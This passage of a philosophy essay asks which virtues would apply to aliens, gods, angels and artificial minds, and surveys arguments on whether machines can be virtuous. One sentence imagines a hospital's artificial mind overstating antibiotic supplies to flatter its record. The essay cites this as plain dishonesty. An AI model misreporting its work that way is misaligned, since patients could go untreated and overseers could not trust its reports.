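Kant also tells us to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Thompson points out that "humanity" here means rational nature, which Martians would also have, and not the species that evolved on this planet.

In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud, whether awake or dreaming, alone or in company. He doubts that they could live together in peace unless they were as pure as angels. He uses the example to describe human beings, who like to find out what others think while withholding their own thoughts. Kant says this habit leads by degrees to deception and finally to lies.

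On Kant's view, the law against lying would hold even on a planet where everyone heard each other's thoughts, though nobody there could break it. The inhabitants would instead need great forbearance, since they would always know what their neighbours thought of them. So a Kantian need not expect every rational species to have our list of duties, because what their shared principle requires depends on each species' constitution. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that we must apply the universal principles to the particular nature of human beings, which we know only from experience.

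### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Kant's argument in the *Groundwork* begins from the assumption that some requirements are unconditional. The idler can reject this. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tries to show that he has accepted such requirements already, simply by acting. This makes her a constitutivist, someone who holds that some norms bind every agent because acting at all commits one to them. Her model is an ordinary one. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and a man who doesn't care whether his structure shelters anybody isn't building a house at all. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues roughly as follows:

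1. A self-conscious being can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it. To go ahead, it needs a reason.
2. To treat something as a reason is to accept a principle that covers other occasions too. Otherwise there is no difference between choosing and giving way to the strongest impulse.
3. People find their principles in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent, a doctor or a member of a pack.
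4. One can give up any particular identity, but not all of them, because without any there would be no reason to do one thing rather than another.
5. The need for some identity comes from being a reflective agent. So anyone who treats her own identities as sources of reasons must also value herself as a reflective agent, or in Kant's terms must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public, in that one agent's reasons can count for another. So she must value humanity in others as well.

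The wolf takes the first step himself when he asks why he should hunt. The second is plausible too: if he idles today because he is tired, but would not count tiredness as a reason tomorrow, it is hard to say that he acted for a reason today. The end of the argument is the most open to attack, because an egoist may accept that his humanity gives him reasons and that yours gives you reasons, but deny that yours gives him any. Korsgaard asks you to imagine tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can carry on, but not quite as before, because you have understood his words and cannot hear them as mere noise. She thinks that in understanding him you have already let his reasons count.

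This describes a decent person well, but a torturer can also understand his victim perfectly and use that understanding to hurt him more. To rule out the torturer, Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that it is a mistake in reasoning to grasp someone's reason and give it no weight. She and the egoist disagree mostly about whether that claim is true.

### A dilemma for Aristotelians

If Korsgaard is right, Aristotelian naturalists face a dilemma. If they agree that reason alone determines the central norms, their view collapses into Kant's, as Woodcock warns. They can instead insist that the human way of living helps determine the norms, but then reason doesn't guarantee that any other species shares them, and naturalists can again only hope that other species' norms overlap with ours.

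Even Thompson, who would confess to immoralism about the Martians, faces the charge that his theory becomes Kantian. Eckert (2025) reports a worry that his naturalism drifts towards a "Kantian apriorism". Thompson does without observation at this level, so one may wonder what nature still contributes. Eckert responds by tying the theory more firmly to nature, using recent work on purpose in biology and on the metaphysics of causal powers. If this succeeds, it answers the charge but makes the norms depend even more on what each species is like.

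As Whyman reports it, Thompson complains that McDowell has not identified anything specifically human, because if self-conscious thought defines our nature, any rational Martian must share that nature. Thompson proposes instead that reason is a different capacity in different life forms. In McDowell's story, wolves receive reason like a new tool, the same one we have. But a living thing's capacities may not be separable from the rest of its nature in this way. Thompson notes that an amoeba and a human cell divide in much the same way, but only the amoeba's division is reproduction. Two creatures might likewise go through similar trains of thought while exercising different capacities, with different standards for reasoning well.

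On this account, a human being who steps back from an impulse is still acting within human nature, because reflection is one of the things human beings do. Thompson holds that we know human nature from within, much as footballers know how to play football. This is his reply to the objection that the account makes ethics idiotically conservative, so that if human beings dance, I should dance too. On this view, the wolf would be asking its question as a wolf, and whether "the others are relying on you" is a good answer would depend on wolfish reason.

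I find, or anyone should find, that this can be true only up to a point.

We can describe the wolf as reasoning only if we suppose that he notices when his beliefs conflict and takes some care in choosing the means to his ends. If even this varied between life forms, "reason" would just be a word for whatever each of them did. So rational beings share a common core, and Thompson allows his Martians objective judgment and concepts. He and the Kantians disagree about whether the core includes anything like justice.

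### What bare agency yields

Kantian ethics does have one advantage over theories based on human nature. Woodcock observes that people cannot use reason to deny that reason binds them, but they can deny being human. A murderer who believes he is turning into a dragon does this, and a habitual liar might do the same by calling herself a "shmuman", a member of a species much like ours in which convenient deception is normal. Woodcock sees no clear practical contradiction in the liar's claim.

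The word is a variation on "shmagent", a term from David Enoch's objection to constitutivism in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Enoch grants for the sake of argument that action has a constitutive aim, such as governing oneself by principles. He then imagines someone who is content to be a shmagent, a being that does much of what agents do but lacks that aim. If we tell her that she is not really acting, she need not care. To change her mind, we would need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the constitution of agency cannot supply one.

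Luca Ferrero (2009) replies that anyone who considers whether to give up agency, and acts on the answer, is still exercising agency. Chess is different, because people can give it up for reasons that have nothing to do with chess. Enoch answers that this makes agency inescapable but doesn't give it authority. A prisoner forced to play chess every day might move the pieces correctly and still have no reason to care about winning.

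Ferrero's reply works best against a human sceptic, who is clearly already an agent. A very different being might be a real shmagent, able to plan, talk and coordinate with others without ever needing to endorse an impulse, because some other mechanism regulated its behaviour. Since it would never ask why it should be an agent, nobody could catch it contradicting itself. Constitutivists can exclude it from the class of rational beings, but then their norms apply to all rational beings partly because of how they define "rational being".

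Sharon Street denies that any particular values follow from agency, even for beings who have it. She agrees with Korsgaard that valuing has constitutive standards, so someone who claims to value an end, but knowingly ignores the means to it for no reason, does not really value it. Her 2009 paper defending "Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, whose strange values fit together without conflict. One, from Derek Parfit, cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Another, Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, aims solely at making others suffer. Most people feel sure that these characters have reason to live differently. Street suggests this is because we imagine them incompletely, as ordinary people with one peculiarity, who would have many other desires that conflict with it. If we imagine them fully, they are more like visitors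 from another planet, and it is much less clear that they are making a mistake.

Korsgaard would say that Caligula treats his own power to set ends as a source of reasons, and that his victims have the same power. But a being can need some values in order to act without valuing its capacity to have them. An intelligent termite might regard its power of choice as useful to the colony and otherwise unimportant. Hume anticipated this problem in a passage that Clewell quotes, where he says that anyone who thinks right and wrong are laws "obligatory on every rational mind" must show that they necessarily influence every well-disposed mind, however different those minds are in other respects. Kantians can reply that Caligula is irrational because the law does not move him, but they still have to identify his error without assuming that other people's suffering counts against his plans.

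Honesty comes closer than some other virtues to following from reason alone. Kant considers a man who wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his plan depends on others not acting as he does. This argument does not rely on sympathy or any other human feeling, and it would apply to Martians who made promises. However, it would be unnecessary among beings who think aloud, since they could not hide their intentions, and it gives a species without promises no reason to start making them.

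Kindness depends more on what a being is like. Kant describes a prosperous man who wishes others no harm but sees no reason to help them. Kant admits that a world of such people could exist, but argues that the man cannot will it because he may one day need help himself. A species whose members were never hungry, injured or lonely could will it. Even among needy beings, the argument supports only a duty to help, which Kant thought a man of cold temperament could fulfil without sympathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, however, Foot counted virtues as "dispositions of the heart", so that someone who helps without caring may fall short in charity.

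Courage is the hardest virtue to derive, since a rational being that felt no fear and could not be hurt would have no use for it. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Foot treated courage as a corrective to the human tendency to be too afraid, and wrote that "everything is seen to depend on what human nature is like". But any agent that can be deflected from its decisions needs some firmness to keep to them, and Kant described virtue itself as a kind of fortitude against what opposes morality within us. Humans may need this firmness to stand their ground in battle or tell an employer the truth, and Foot's nervous Martians might need it to open a letter about next year.

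## Virtues as answers to needs and dangers

Foot's nervous Martians and human soldiers need courage for different things because different things frighten them. This suggests that we could also extend ethics to strange beings by starting from the difficulties they face, rather than from their species or from reason as such. A being has a use for courage if it has something to fear, and for generosity if it has something to give. To learn which virtues it could have, we would ask what it needs and what can go wrong for it.

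### Nussbaum's spheres

Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, finds this method in Aristotle. She argues that an ethics of virtue can do more than describe what each society happens to admire. Aristotle plainly thought so too. He considered it stupid that Greeks used to go about armed and buy their wives from one another, and that a law in Cyme convicted a man of homicide if his accuser could bring enough witnesses from among the accuser's own relatives. He said that people in general want what is good, not what their ancestors did.

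When Aristotle introduces a virtue, he first names a part of life in which more or less every human being has to make choices. Nussbaum calls this a sphere of experience. He then defines the virtue in two stages:

1. In the thin definition, the virtue is whatever it is to be reliably disposed to choose and respond well in that sphere.
2. The thick definition adds what choosing well there consists in, and this is where people disagree.

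Courage belongs to the sphere of fear, especially the fear of death. Moderation belongs to the bodily appetites, justice to the distribution of limited resources, generosity to the use of one's property where others are concerned, and practical wisdom to planning one's life. Nussbaum lists eleven main spheres, one of which includes joking in company. Aristotle admits that several of the virtues have no name in Greek, which suggests that he was not just collecting the terms of praise his society used.

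Nussbaum compares this with the way people came to talk about thunder. They heard a noise in the clouds and named it before anyone could explain it. Those who blamed Zeus and those with a better theory were giving rival accounts of the same noise. Likewise, she treats Aristotle's greatness of soul and Christian humility as rival answers to one question, how to regard one's own worth, rather than as unrelated ideals. Everyone faces this question, even people who have no word for it, and anyone who doesn't respond to it well responds badly.

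Nussbaum was concerned with human cultures, but her method gives us a simple test for other beings. A being shares a virtue with us if it shares the sphere of experience that the virtue governs. We can apply the test to one virtue at a time, without knowing the being's ancestry. If wookies depend on one another's word, honesty is a virtue in wookies, whatever else they lack. We can also use the test to find virtues that humans do not have. Aristotle thought that no virtue governs listening to attractive sounds, and Nussbaum explains that questions of virtue usually arise where choice is both unavoidable and somewhat difficult. Creatures so absorbed by music that they forgot to eat would need a virtue for listening.

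Nussbaum's answer to relativists gives little help in deciding whether an alien shares a given sphere of experience. Relativists object that no human experience is independent of culture, since people learn even how to fear death and what to find appetising. She grants much of this, but points to eight things that human lives have in common: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the desire to understand, practical reason, helpless infancy, sociability and humour. As an example of what culture cannot alter, she quotes the observation that Africans and Asians burn their dietary calories just as Europeans and Americans do. This is a good answer to relativists about human cultures, but of the eight, only practical reason and perhaps the desire to understand seem likely in every rational being, and a being could have both without needing food, having a childhood or having a sense of humour.

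### Gods and angels

Aristotle's gods share almost none of the spheres. He explains why in the chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* where he mocks the idea of gods returning deposits. Virtues of character concern the passions, and some of these virtues seem to arise from the body, so they belong to what he calls our "composite nature". They also depend on external conditions. A generous man needs money, a brave man needs power, and a temperate man needs the opportunity to be intemperate. Contemplation needs hardly anything external. But even a philosopher lives among other people and has a body to feed, so he will choose to act virtuously insofar as he is human.

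A castaway with no money and no company also lacks what he would need to be generous, but his circumstances could change. If a second survivor washed ashore hungry, the castaway could share his fish or keep it, and either choice would show his character. No change in circumstances could give one of Aristotle's gods a chance to be generous, so the god is neither generous nor stingy. Nussbaum's claim that everyone responds either well or badly holds only for those who are in the relevant sphere.

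All this depends on Aristotle's idea of a god whose only activity is contemplation. Homer's gods bargain and hold banquets, and in the *Iliad* the mortal Diomedes wounds the god Ares. Such gods would have a use for honesty, temperance and some kind of courage.

Thomas Aquinas accepted that angels have virtues, but he also held that they have no bodies. In *Question 59. The will of the angels*, available in English from New Advent, he says that human temperance deals with desires for the pleasures of the senses, and that human fortitude, or courage, deals with fear and daring. These passions belong to the part of us that senses, which angels lack, so neither virtue has anything to regulate in an angel. Angels do have a will, however, because they understand what is good in general and incline towards it. Aquinas therefore gives the two words new meanings for angels. An angel is temperate in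 that it wills with moderation, in conformity with the divine will, and it has fortitude in that it carries out the divine will firmly.

Charity needs no such adjustment, because Aquinas already places it in the will. To love in this sense is to wish someone well, which an angel can do as readily as a human being. Angels also choose, but without deliberating, since they grasp at once what human beings have to work out.

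Temperance and fortitude are the hardest virtues to extend to angels. In humans they are easy to tell apart, since refusing a third glass of wine is very different from standing one's ground in battle. In an angel, both amount to willing as God wills, and they differ only in the manner of willing. Aquinas arguably keeps only the names of these virtues, though he also believed that the demons were angels who had sinned. If a being with no bodily appetites can still go wrong, it too has a use for the firmness that Kant called fortitude.

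### Hume's weak creatures and Hart's crabs

An angel's justice matters more to other people than its temperance does. David Hume thought justice exists only because of certain facts about human life. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines changing these facts one at a time. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would mark off property. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need property or promises either. In a shipwreck or a famine, the ordinary rules lapse because keeping them no longer helps people stay alive.

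Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that, however badly we treated them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, so they have something like social relations with their masters. But Hume holds that society in the full sense requires a degree of equality. His weak creatures neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

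Nussbaum's scheme gives a different result. Suppose that the creatures and their masters share an island with a limited supply of food. Someone has to decide who eats it, and that decision belongs to the sphere of justice as she describes it, so the masters will divide the food either well or badly. Hume in effect draws the sphere more narrowly, as cooperation among parties who can make trouble for one another, and the masters fall outside it. Whether beings share a sphere therefore depends partly on how we describe it. Here the description determines whether the strong owe the weak any justice, and so whether sufficiently powerful aliens would owe any to human beings.

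Hume's narrower description explains why people would set up rules of property. It is less convincing about whom the rules should protect, because the people most in need of justice are often those who cannot retaliate. Hume himself gives a reason for caution when he says that Europeans, impressed by their own superiority, imagined that they stood in this relation to the American Indians and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

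In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes the same kind of argument about law. He asks us to suppose that human beings became invulnerable to one another, like giant land crabs with impenetrable shells, and could extract food from the air by some internal process. Rules against violence would then lose the necessity they have for us, and so would the basic rules of property, which allow food to grow and stay with its owner until someone eats it.

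The blogger michaelgheller, in *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*, reproduces part of a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where Hart lists the facts more fully. There are five:

- People can easily injure and kill one another.
- They are roughly equal, in that no one is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help.
- Their altruism has limits. Angels, who are never tempted to harm anyone, would not need rules against harm, and devils who would destroy others at any cost to themselves could not live by such rules.
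- Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, and people have to work for them.
- Their understanding and strength of will have limits too, so some will break rules that it is in their own long-term interest to keep.

Hart assumes that people want to survive and to live near one another. Given that aim, the facts provide a reason for having certain rules. He distinguishes such a reason from a cause. Perhaps people can't grow up to follow any rules unless someone feeds them in a certain way in infancy, but that is not their reason for following them.

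Only some of these facts might be true of another species. Hart's crabs cannot kill or starve one another, but they could still break promises, spread rumours, or refuse to speak to a neighbour. They would have some use for honesty and kindness, but almost none for a law against murder. Hart was asking only what a legal system must contain, so even for human beings his argument sets only a minimum standard of conduct, which a coward or a miser could meet by never killing or stealing.

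### Dolphins, turtles and Odysseus

Hume and Hart mostly have healthy adults in mind. But every human begins life as something like one of Hume's weak creatures, unable to make anyone regret treating them badly, and many return to that condition through illness or old age. Alasdair MacIntyre starts from this fact in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Nussbaum had earlier named him among the philosophers who tied virtue to local norms, but in this book he gives virtue a basis in biology.

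MacIntyre compares human beings with dolphins. Dolphins live in groups, recognise one another and coordinate their hunting. He argues that they have reasons for what they do, although they have no language to state them in. They also have a good of their own, which they can achieve only with the help of other dolphins. Human reasoning grows out of the same kind of life. Language lets humans step back and judge their reasons, but children acquire that ability only because others feed, protect and correct them for years without expecting anything in return.

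MacIntyre concludes that human beings need what he calls virtues of acknowledged dependence. One is a generosity that goes beyond fair exchange, which we need because infants cannot repay their parents and the people we later help are often not the people who helped us. Others are virtues of receiving, such as gratitude and patience with a clumsy helper. Aristotle's great-souled man falls short of this standard because he is ashamed to receive benefits and prefers to forget those he has received.

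Sea turtles hatch on a beach and never meet their parents. A rational species that started life this way, with its knowledge inborn, would owe no one for its upbringing. On MacIntyre's argument, its members would have a reason to acquire the virtues of dependence only if the adults fell ill, grew old or otherwise came to need one another. Dolphins cannot reflect on their reasons, but they are closer to us in their dependence on one another than rational turtles would be. We can therefore infer little from a being's intelligence about which virtues of dependence it needs.

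Immortality would remove a different set of needs. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus a life without age or death if he will stay with her, but he chooses to go home to a wife who will grow old. Nussbaum discusses his choice in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), and argues that much of what we value in human life gets its point from human limits. Immortal gods can't risk their lives for one another, so they can't have the courage of someone who does. Their love would also be different, since they would never have to care for someone they might lose. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes a similar remark from one of her earlier books, that "each salient Aristotelian virtue seems inseparable from a risk of harm".

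An immortal could still be harmed, though. One whose enemies could bury him alive for ever would have more to fear from them than any mortal has. Nussbaum allows that every form of life has limits, including the life we imagine for a god. Yet in the same discussion she says that an immortal being's values and virtues would be so different that it makes no sense to include that being in our search for the good. The second claim seems too sweeping if the first is true. An immortal who can suffer, lose an argument or run short of something shares some spheres of experience with us and lacks others, and we would have to go through the virtues one by one to find out which ones he shares.

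### A mind with a backup

Consider a rational mind whose owners can copy it and restore it from a backup. It does not eat or age, and it remembers everything it has experienced. Suppose it runs the medicine store of a large hospital and cares how the work goes. The table covers six virtues and leaves open whether anyone could build such a mind.

| Virtue | What remains | What changes | What loses its object |
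|---|---|---|---|
| Courage | Keeping to a sound decision under threat | Destruction may cost it only the time since its last backup, but tampering with its values is a serious danger | Facing hunger, illness and old age |
| Temperance | Restraint about whatever it tends to overdo | The temptations might be curiosity or the use of computing power | Moderation in food, drink and sex |
| Justice | Giving patients, staff and other minds their due | Copies make it harder to count the claimants | Claims to food of its own |
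| Honesty | Not misleading people who rely on its reports | It cannot plead that it forgot, and it has more confidences to keep | Taking care not to misremember |
| Generosity | Giving up resources that it could use itself | It can often give away knowledge, and even the labour of a copy, at little cost | Sharing a meal, or giving years out of a short life |
| Practical wisdom | Seeing what a particular patient or colleague needs | A new copy begins with all the experience of the old one | Planning for its own old age |

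How much courage the mind needs depends on its situation. If it saved its last backup an hour ago, it would take little courage to send its only machine into a burning storeroom for the insulin. If the backup is ten years old, it would risk losing ten years of work and friendship. No backup helps against a manager who threatens to alter what the mind cares about and then overwrite the old copies. Much also depends on whether the mind should regard the restored version as itself, because if it should not, it faces death much as we do. Eric Schwitzgebel's cases of dividing persons make that question harder to answer.

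Justice is still needed in almost its usual form, because the patients need their medicines and there may not be enough. But if the hospital gives each member of staff an equal share of computing time, the mind can get ten shares by making nine copies of itself. Hart points out that our moral and legal life depends on our recognising one another as the same individuals over long periods, which we could not do if our bodies changed shape too quickly and irregularly. Copying causes a similar problem. If one copy promises a ward twenty doses and another gives them to someone else, it may be unclear who broke the promise.

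Perfect memory makes honesty easier in one way, since the mind never misremembers a delivery. But it also remembers every dosage error a nurse made in her first week and everything she said in tears afterwards. Forgetting gives humans some help in being tactful and forgiving. Without it, the mind would need to judge which true things to leave unsaid, and might have to learn to treat a colleague as though an old mistake no longer mattered.

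A new copy of the mind could have twenty years' experience in its first minute, though it might not be the right experience. This conflicts with Aristotle's assumption that experience takes time, which was why he thought the young could be good at mathematics but not practically wise. The mind could perhaps recover from a bad decision about its own future by restoring an earlier version of itself, but its patients have no earlier version to restore. If it grew used to undoing its own mistakes, it might be slow to see how much a wrong dose matters to someone with one life.

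Most of what remains in the table is there because the mind works among vulnerable people. In a hospital, it has plenty of use for justice, honesty and generosity, because the people around it can go without medicine, believe a false report or need a favour. It would have little use for these virtues if it worked alone on a distant moon. An invulnerable being therefore remains within any sphere it shares with vulnerable people.

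In *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, Marius Dorobantu (2024) speculates about a similar being, a conscious artificial mind that can choose freely. He asks what virtues it could have by its own standards, apart from how well it serves human purposes. He expects them to differ from ours because its body, needs, memory, self-knowledge and sense of time would also differ. His candidates include empathy with vast numbers of people at once, almost infinite patience, unchanging adherence to principles, absolute transparency about its own decisions, and boundless curiosity. He notes that monotheists have attributed many of these traits to God.

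Dorobantu mostly takes familiar traits and removes their limits, so the resemblance is not surprising. Nussbaum instead starts with a difficulty and looks for the trait that deals with it. Several of Dorobantu's candidates look doubtful when we ask what difficulty they deal with. Dorobantu also has doubts. He says that for humans, patience means overcoming an urge to act quickly, so patience with no such urge to overcome is missing something. He says much the same about sticking to principles.

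A person can have a virtue without struggling against temptation. Aristotle distinguished a temperate person, who has no strong bad appetites, from a self-controlled one, who has them but resists them, and the temperate person is the better of the two. Foot's idea of courage as a corrective, which she extended to other virtues, fits this distinction. Such a virtue corrects a temptation that human beings in general are prone to, so someone who happens not to feel the temptation can still have the virtue. By that standard, patience would not be a virtue in a kind of mind that never found waiting hard.

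But the mind Dorobantu describes might not find waiting easy. He cites James Lovelock's suggestion that a fast artificial mind might experience time ten thousand times more slowly than we do and watch us as we watch plants grow. To such a mind, a nurse's five-second sentence would seem to last about fourteen hours, so if it could be bored, patience might be its hardest virtue.

Two of his other suggestions answer real difficulties. A mind that learns and changes quickly will find it hard to keep commitments it made when it understood less, so it needs what Dorobantu calls temporal consistency. He thinks this is the closest of these traits to a human virtue. He also imagines a kind of temperance in which a mind limits its own access to certain knowledge, especially about itself, because it thinks it will be better for not knowing. The mind in the hospital might need something similar if it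 could read every patient's private letters and was curious about them. That gives temperance something definite to restrain, which it didn't have in Aquinas's angels.

### Are the shared spheres too thin?

We can always make a being share a sphere by describing the sphere more broadly. The hospital's mind has no bodily appetites, but it can have temperance if temperance concerns whatever one tends to overdo. But "don't overdo things" is hardly advice, whereas "drink less wine" is useful. An objector may say that every virtue on the list has this problem, because any sphere broad enough to include aliens is too broad to guide conduct.

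Nussbaum discusses the related objection that a problem shared by all human cultures need not have a single solution. She recognises that her comparison with thunder is misleading here. People who heard thunder had already encountered the thing they wanted to define, but people who fear death have encountered only the danger, and they can't work out from that alone what it would be to face it well.

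She replies that the method need not always yield a single answer. Several accounts of a virtue may survive criticism, but it is still worth eliminating the bad ones, such as the idea of justice behind the law in Cyme. A general account can also leave room for local detail. Friends in England and friends in ancient Athens have different customs about visiting, but both can satisfy Aristotle's criteria, which are that friends wish each other well, benefit and enjoy each other, know that they do, share an idea of the good, and in some sense live together. Finally, a decision can depend on local circumstances and still be objectively right, as a navigator's decision depends on the weather.

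*Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* applies the method to friendship, criticising Aristotle's account and offering an alternative that draws on contemporary ideas of friendship. We could imagine doing the same for two minds like the one in the hospital. Wishing each other well would mean much the same for them as it does for us. Living together might mean sharing a machine or exchanging messages, and we would have to learn which of these mattered to them. The general account would still exclude some relationships. If one mind dropped the other as soon as it had copied everything useful that the other knew, we could say that it had not been a friend.

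The reply also works for the mind's dealings with humans, because the thick definitions come largely from human needs that we already understand. For example, if the mind overstates the supply of antibiotics to make its record look better, a patient may go without them. We can recognize this as dishonest without a theory of the mind's flourishing.

We have less basis for criticising a practice when it involves no human beings. Nussbaum holds that the standards for criticising a practice must come from inside human life, and often from the society in question. A critic of the law in Cyme could appeal to what its citizens wanted from a court. Suppose that some Martians have too little food and give nearly all of it to the strongest. Because their food is scarce, they share the sphere of justice with us in the plainest sense. The weak Martians presumably fare badly by what Nussbaum in later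 work calls a species norm, a standard of a good life typical of their kind. If their hunger counts against the custom, we can rule the custom out as we ruled out the law in Cyme. But the thin definition of justice doesn't settle whose hunger counts, and a Martian Callicles would say that only the hunger of the strong does.

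## Whether machines can have virtues or a good of their own

The mind in the hospital cared how its work went only because we supposed that it did. An engineer who builds a real machine to run a medicine store can't suppose this. She can check that the doses are right and the reports true, but Aristotle thought that a virtue takes more than correct results. In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he notes that a man can produce something grammatical by luck, or because somebody prompts him, without knowing any grammar. Virtue also demands more than a craft does. A well-made pot is good whatever the potter had in mind, but a person acts justly, and does not merely do what is just, only if

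- she knows what she is doing,
- she chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake, and
- she acts from a firm and unchanging character.

That character comes from the kind of upbringing McDowell described, which Aristotle calls habituation. Virtue also requires the right feelings, since someone who hates being fair is not yet a just person. Most arguments that machines cannot be virtuous start from the requirement of feeling, choice or habituation.

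### Doing right and being good

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022) ask whether social robots, such as the companions that care homes brought in for isolated residents during the COVID-19 pandemic, could be virtuous. They argue that a virtuous person does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way, and that AI meets none of these requirements. Crisp had earlier distinguished a virtuous action, which is whatever a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, from an action done out of the virtue itself. They accept that robots can do the first but not the second, which is why they hold that robots fail even the requirement about right action.

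Suppose a passer-by sees that a car is about to hit a child and pushes her out of the way. A stone rolling down the hillside might also knock the child clear, and so might a robot. Constantinescu and Crisp accept that the robot is more like the passer-by than the stone if it has a general aim, such as protecting children, and has to work out what that aim requires in this situation. They also grant that AI might now or soon act with knowledge and choose actions for their own sake, but they say it lacks the firm character that virtue also requires.

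Constantinescu and Crisp mean more than stability here. Stability alone looks like the easiest of Aristotle's conditions for a machine to meet, because a program's dispositions won't change if its developers leave it alone. But a person's character shows over a whole life, and connects how he treats his children with how he does his accounts. A robot that is gentle with one resident and deals with no one else has no such life. This is a good objection to companion robots with narrow jobs. It would have little force against a machine that had lived and worked among people for thirty years, and the two philosophers say they are discussing present and near-future AI.

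They think it obvious that AI has no feelings and give the point only a few lines, but it deserves more attention. Aristotle's temperate man has no strong appetites to resist, and he is also glad to be sober. A robot that never minds telling the truth may resemble him in having nothing to resist, but that doesn't make it glad to be honest.

Whether a machine could have the right feelings depends on what a feeling is. If fear is a state that draws attention to a danger and makes some options hard to consider, engineers could presumably build it. If fear also has to feel like something, the machine would have to be conscious, and nobody knows whether a machine can be. Aristotle would have required a bodily process as well. In *On the Soul*, he says that one can describe anger as a desire for retaliation or as a boiling of the blood around the heart, and he thinks a full account needs both.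 A machine without blood could meet at most the first description.

### Wise adults and nice teenagers

Aristotle distinguishes natural virtue, which a well-disposed child can have, from full virtue, which also needs practical wisdom. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons begin by granting, for the sake of argument, that training on a large set of praiseworthy decisions could give an AI the behaviour that goes with natural virtue. They call this the "nice teenager level", after Hursthouse's remark that nice adolescents mean well but often can't tell what a situation calls for.

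Groff and Symons deny that AI could go further. If a woman asks whether her late father suffered, and he did, kindness and honesty conflict. A wise person would consider what the answer will do to her now, what she will find out later, and what happens to trust in a family where people tell such lies. Groff and Symons think that no rule settles cases like this except "do what the wise person would do", which nobody can turn into code. In their view, training on examples doesn't help either, because the machine can only extrapolate from past cases, and the wise person's skill lies in seeing when a case differs from them.

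Their main illustration is Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. Its developers trained it to follow a list of rules, such as not lying and not pretending to have a body, but gave it no way to decide between rules that conflict. This criticism of Sparrow is fair, but it has dated quickly, since later chatbots readily discuss conflicts between honesty and kindness and reach different verdicts in different cases. Those verdicts may or may not be wise, but the inability to weigh one principle against another was specific to Sparrow's design.

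Groff and Symons also argue that no machine can have practical wisdom. In their view, a program consists of sequences of the form "in circumstances *x*, do *y*", and practical wisdom is a power that cannot be broken down into such sequences, even very long or probabilistic ones. Constantinescu and Crisp make a similar point when they contrast ethical deliberation with mathematical calculation.

The obvious reply is that the brain seems to work in the same way. Each neuron fires or does not fire under fairly simple conditions, yet a person with some 86 billion of them can console a widow well. If wisdom can arise from parts that follow rules, the simplicity of a computer's parts does not show that a computer cannot be wise. Groff and Symons answer that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must also believe in real powers that do not reduce to regular sequences of events. This is consistent,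 but it rests the argument on a claim about metaphysics rather than on anything particular to machines. A reader who thinks that brains fully obey physical laws and that some people are wise will have to reject the argument.

A better objection is that virtues are acquired by habituation, which requires experience of one's own. A boy learns to share partly by sharing, and by seeing his sister's face when he doesn't. A language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of bereavement, but none of those losses happened to it or to anyone it knew. Reading about other people's experience might replace having one's own. Clever teenagers who have read many novels can still lack good judgment, which is some evidence against this, but they have read far less than the model. The objection would not apply to a robot that spent years in a household and learned from its own mistakes there.

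### Whose ends?

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that a machine cannot choose in the sense that ethics requires. Aristotle calls an act voluntary when its origin is in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances of the act. They say a machine gets its power from outside and its goal from its designers, and can only look for efficient means to that goal. A cash machine that pays out the right sum is reliable but not honest. If programmers gave it an explicit rule about honesty, it would still only be following its program.

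Nobody is likely to argue that cash machines are honest. Sison and Redín's point about goals is less secure, because Aristotle says something similar about people. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On his view, people also want to flourish by nature rather than by choice, and their upbringing shapes what they take flourishing to be. Sison and Redín therefore need to show how a goal given by an engineer differs from one that a person gets from nature and upbringing.

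One plausible difference between people and machines whose goals were given to them by others is that people can question those goals. A daughter whose parents raised her to run the family shop can come to ask whether running it is worthwhile, as McDowell's rational wolf asked about hunting. If a machine could never ask this about its goal, it would lack something that matters a great deal to choice. But some machines might be able to ask. Whether a particular machine can depends on how it works, and the fact that someone built it doesn't settle this.

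Sison and Redín also rely on Aristotle's distinction between production (*poiesis*), which aims at a separate product, and action (*praxis*), whose point lies in the doing. Carpentry is production because its point is the object made, such as a chair. Generosity is action, and it matters whether the giver wanted to help or only to be seen helping. Sison and Redín assign machines to production, where excellence is a matter of technique. This suits a robot that assembles chairs, but it fits badly with a robot that sits up all night with a frightened patient, because that robot makes nothing. They could reply that the sitting serves the hospital's ends and not the robot's, but then their argument again depends on whose ends the activity serves.

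Sison and Redín base their position on the view that consciousness, intention and free will belong together, and only to living human beings. They say they would not hesitate to recognise a machine with all these attributes as a moral agent, but they think no such machine could exist.

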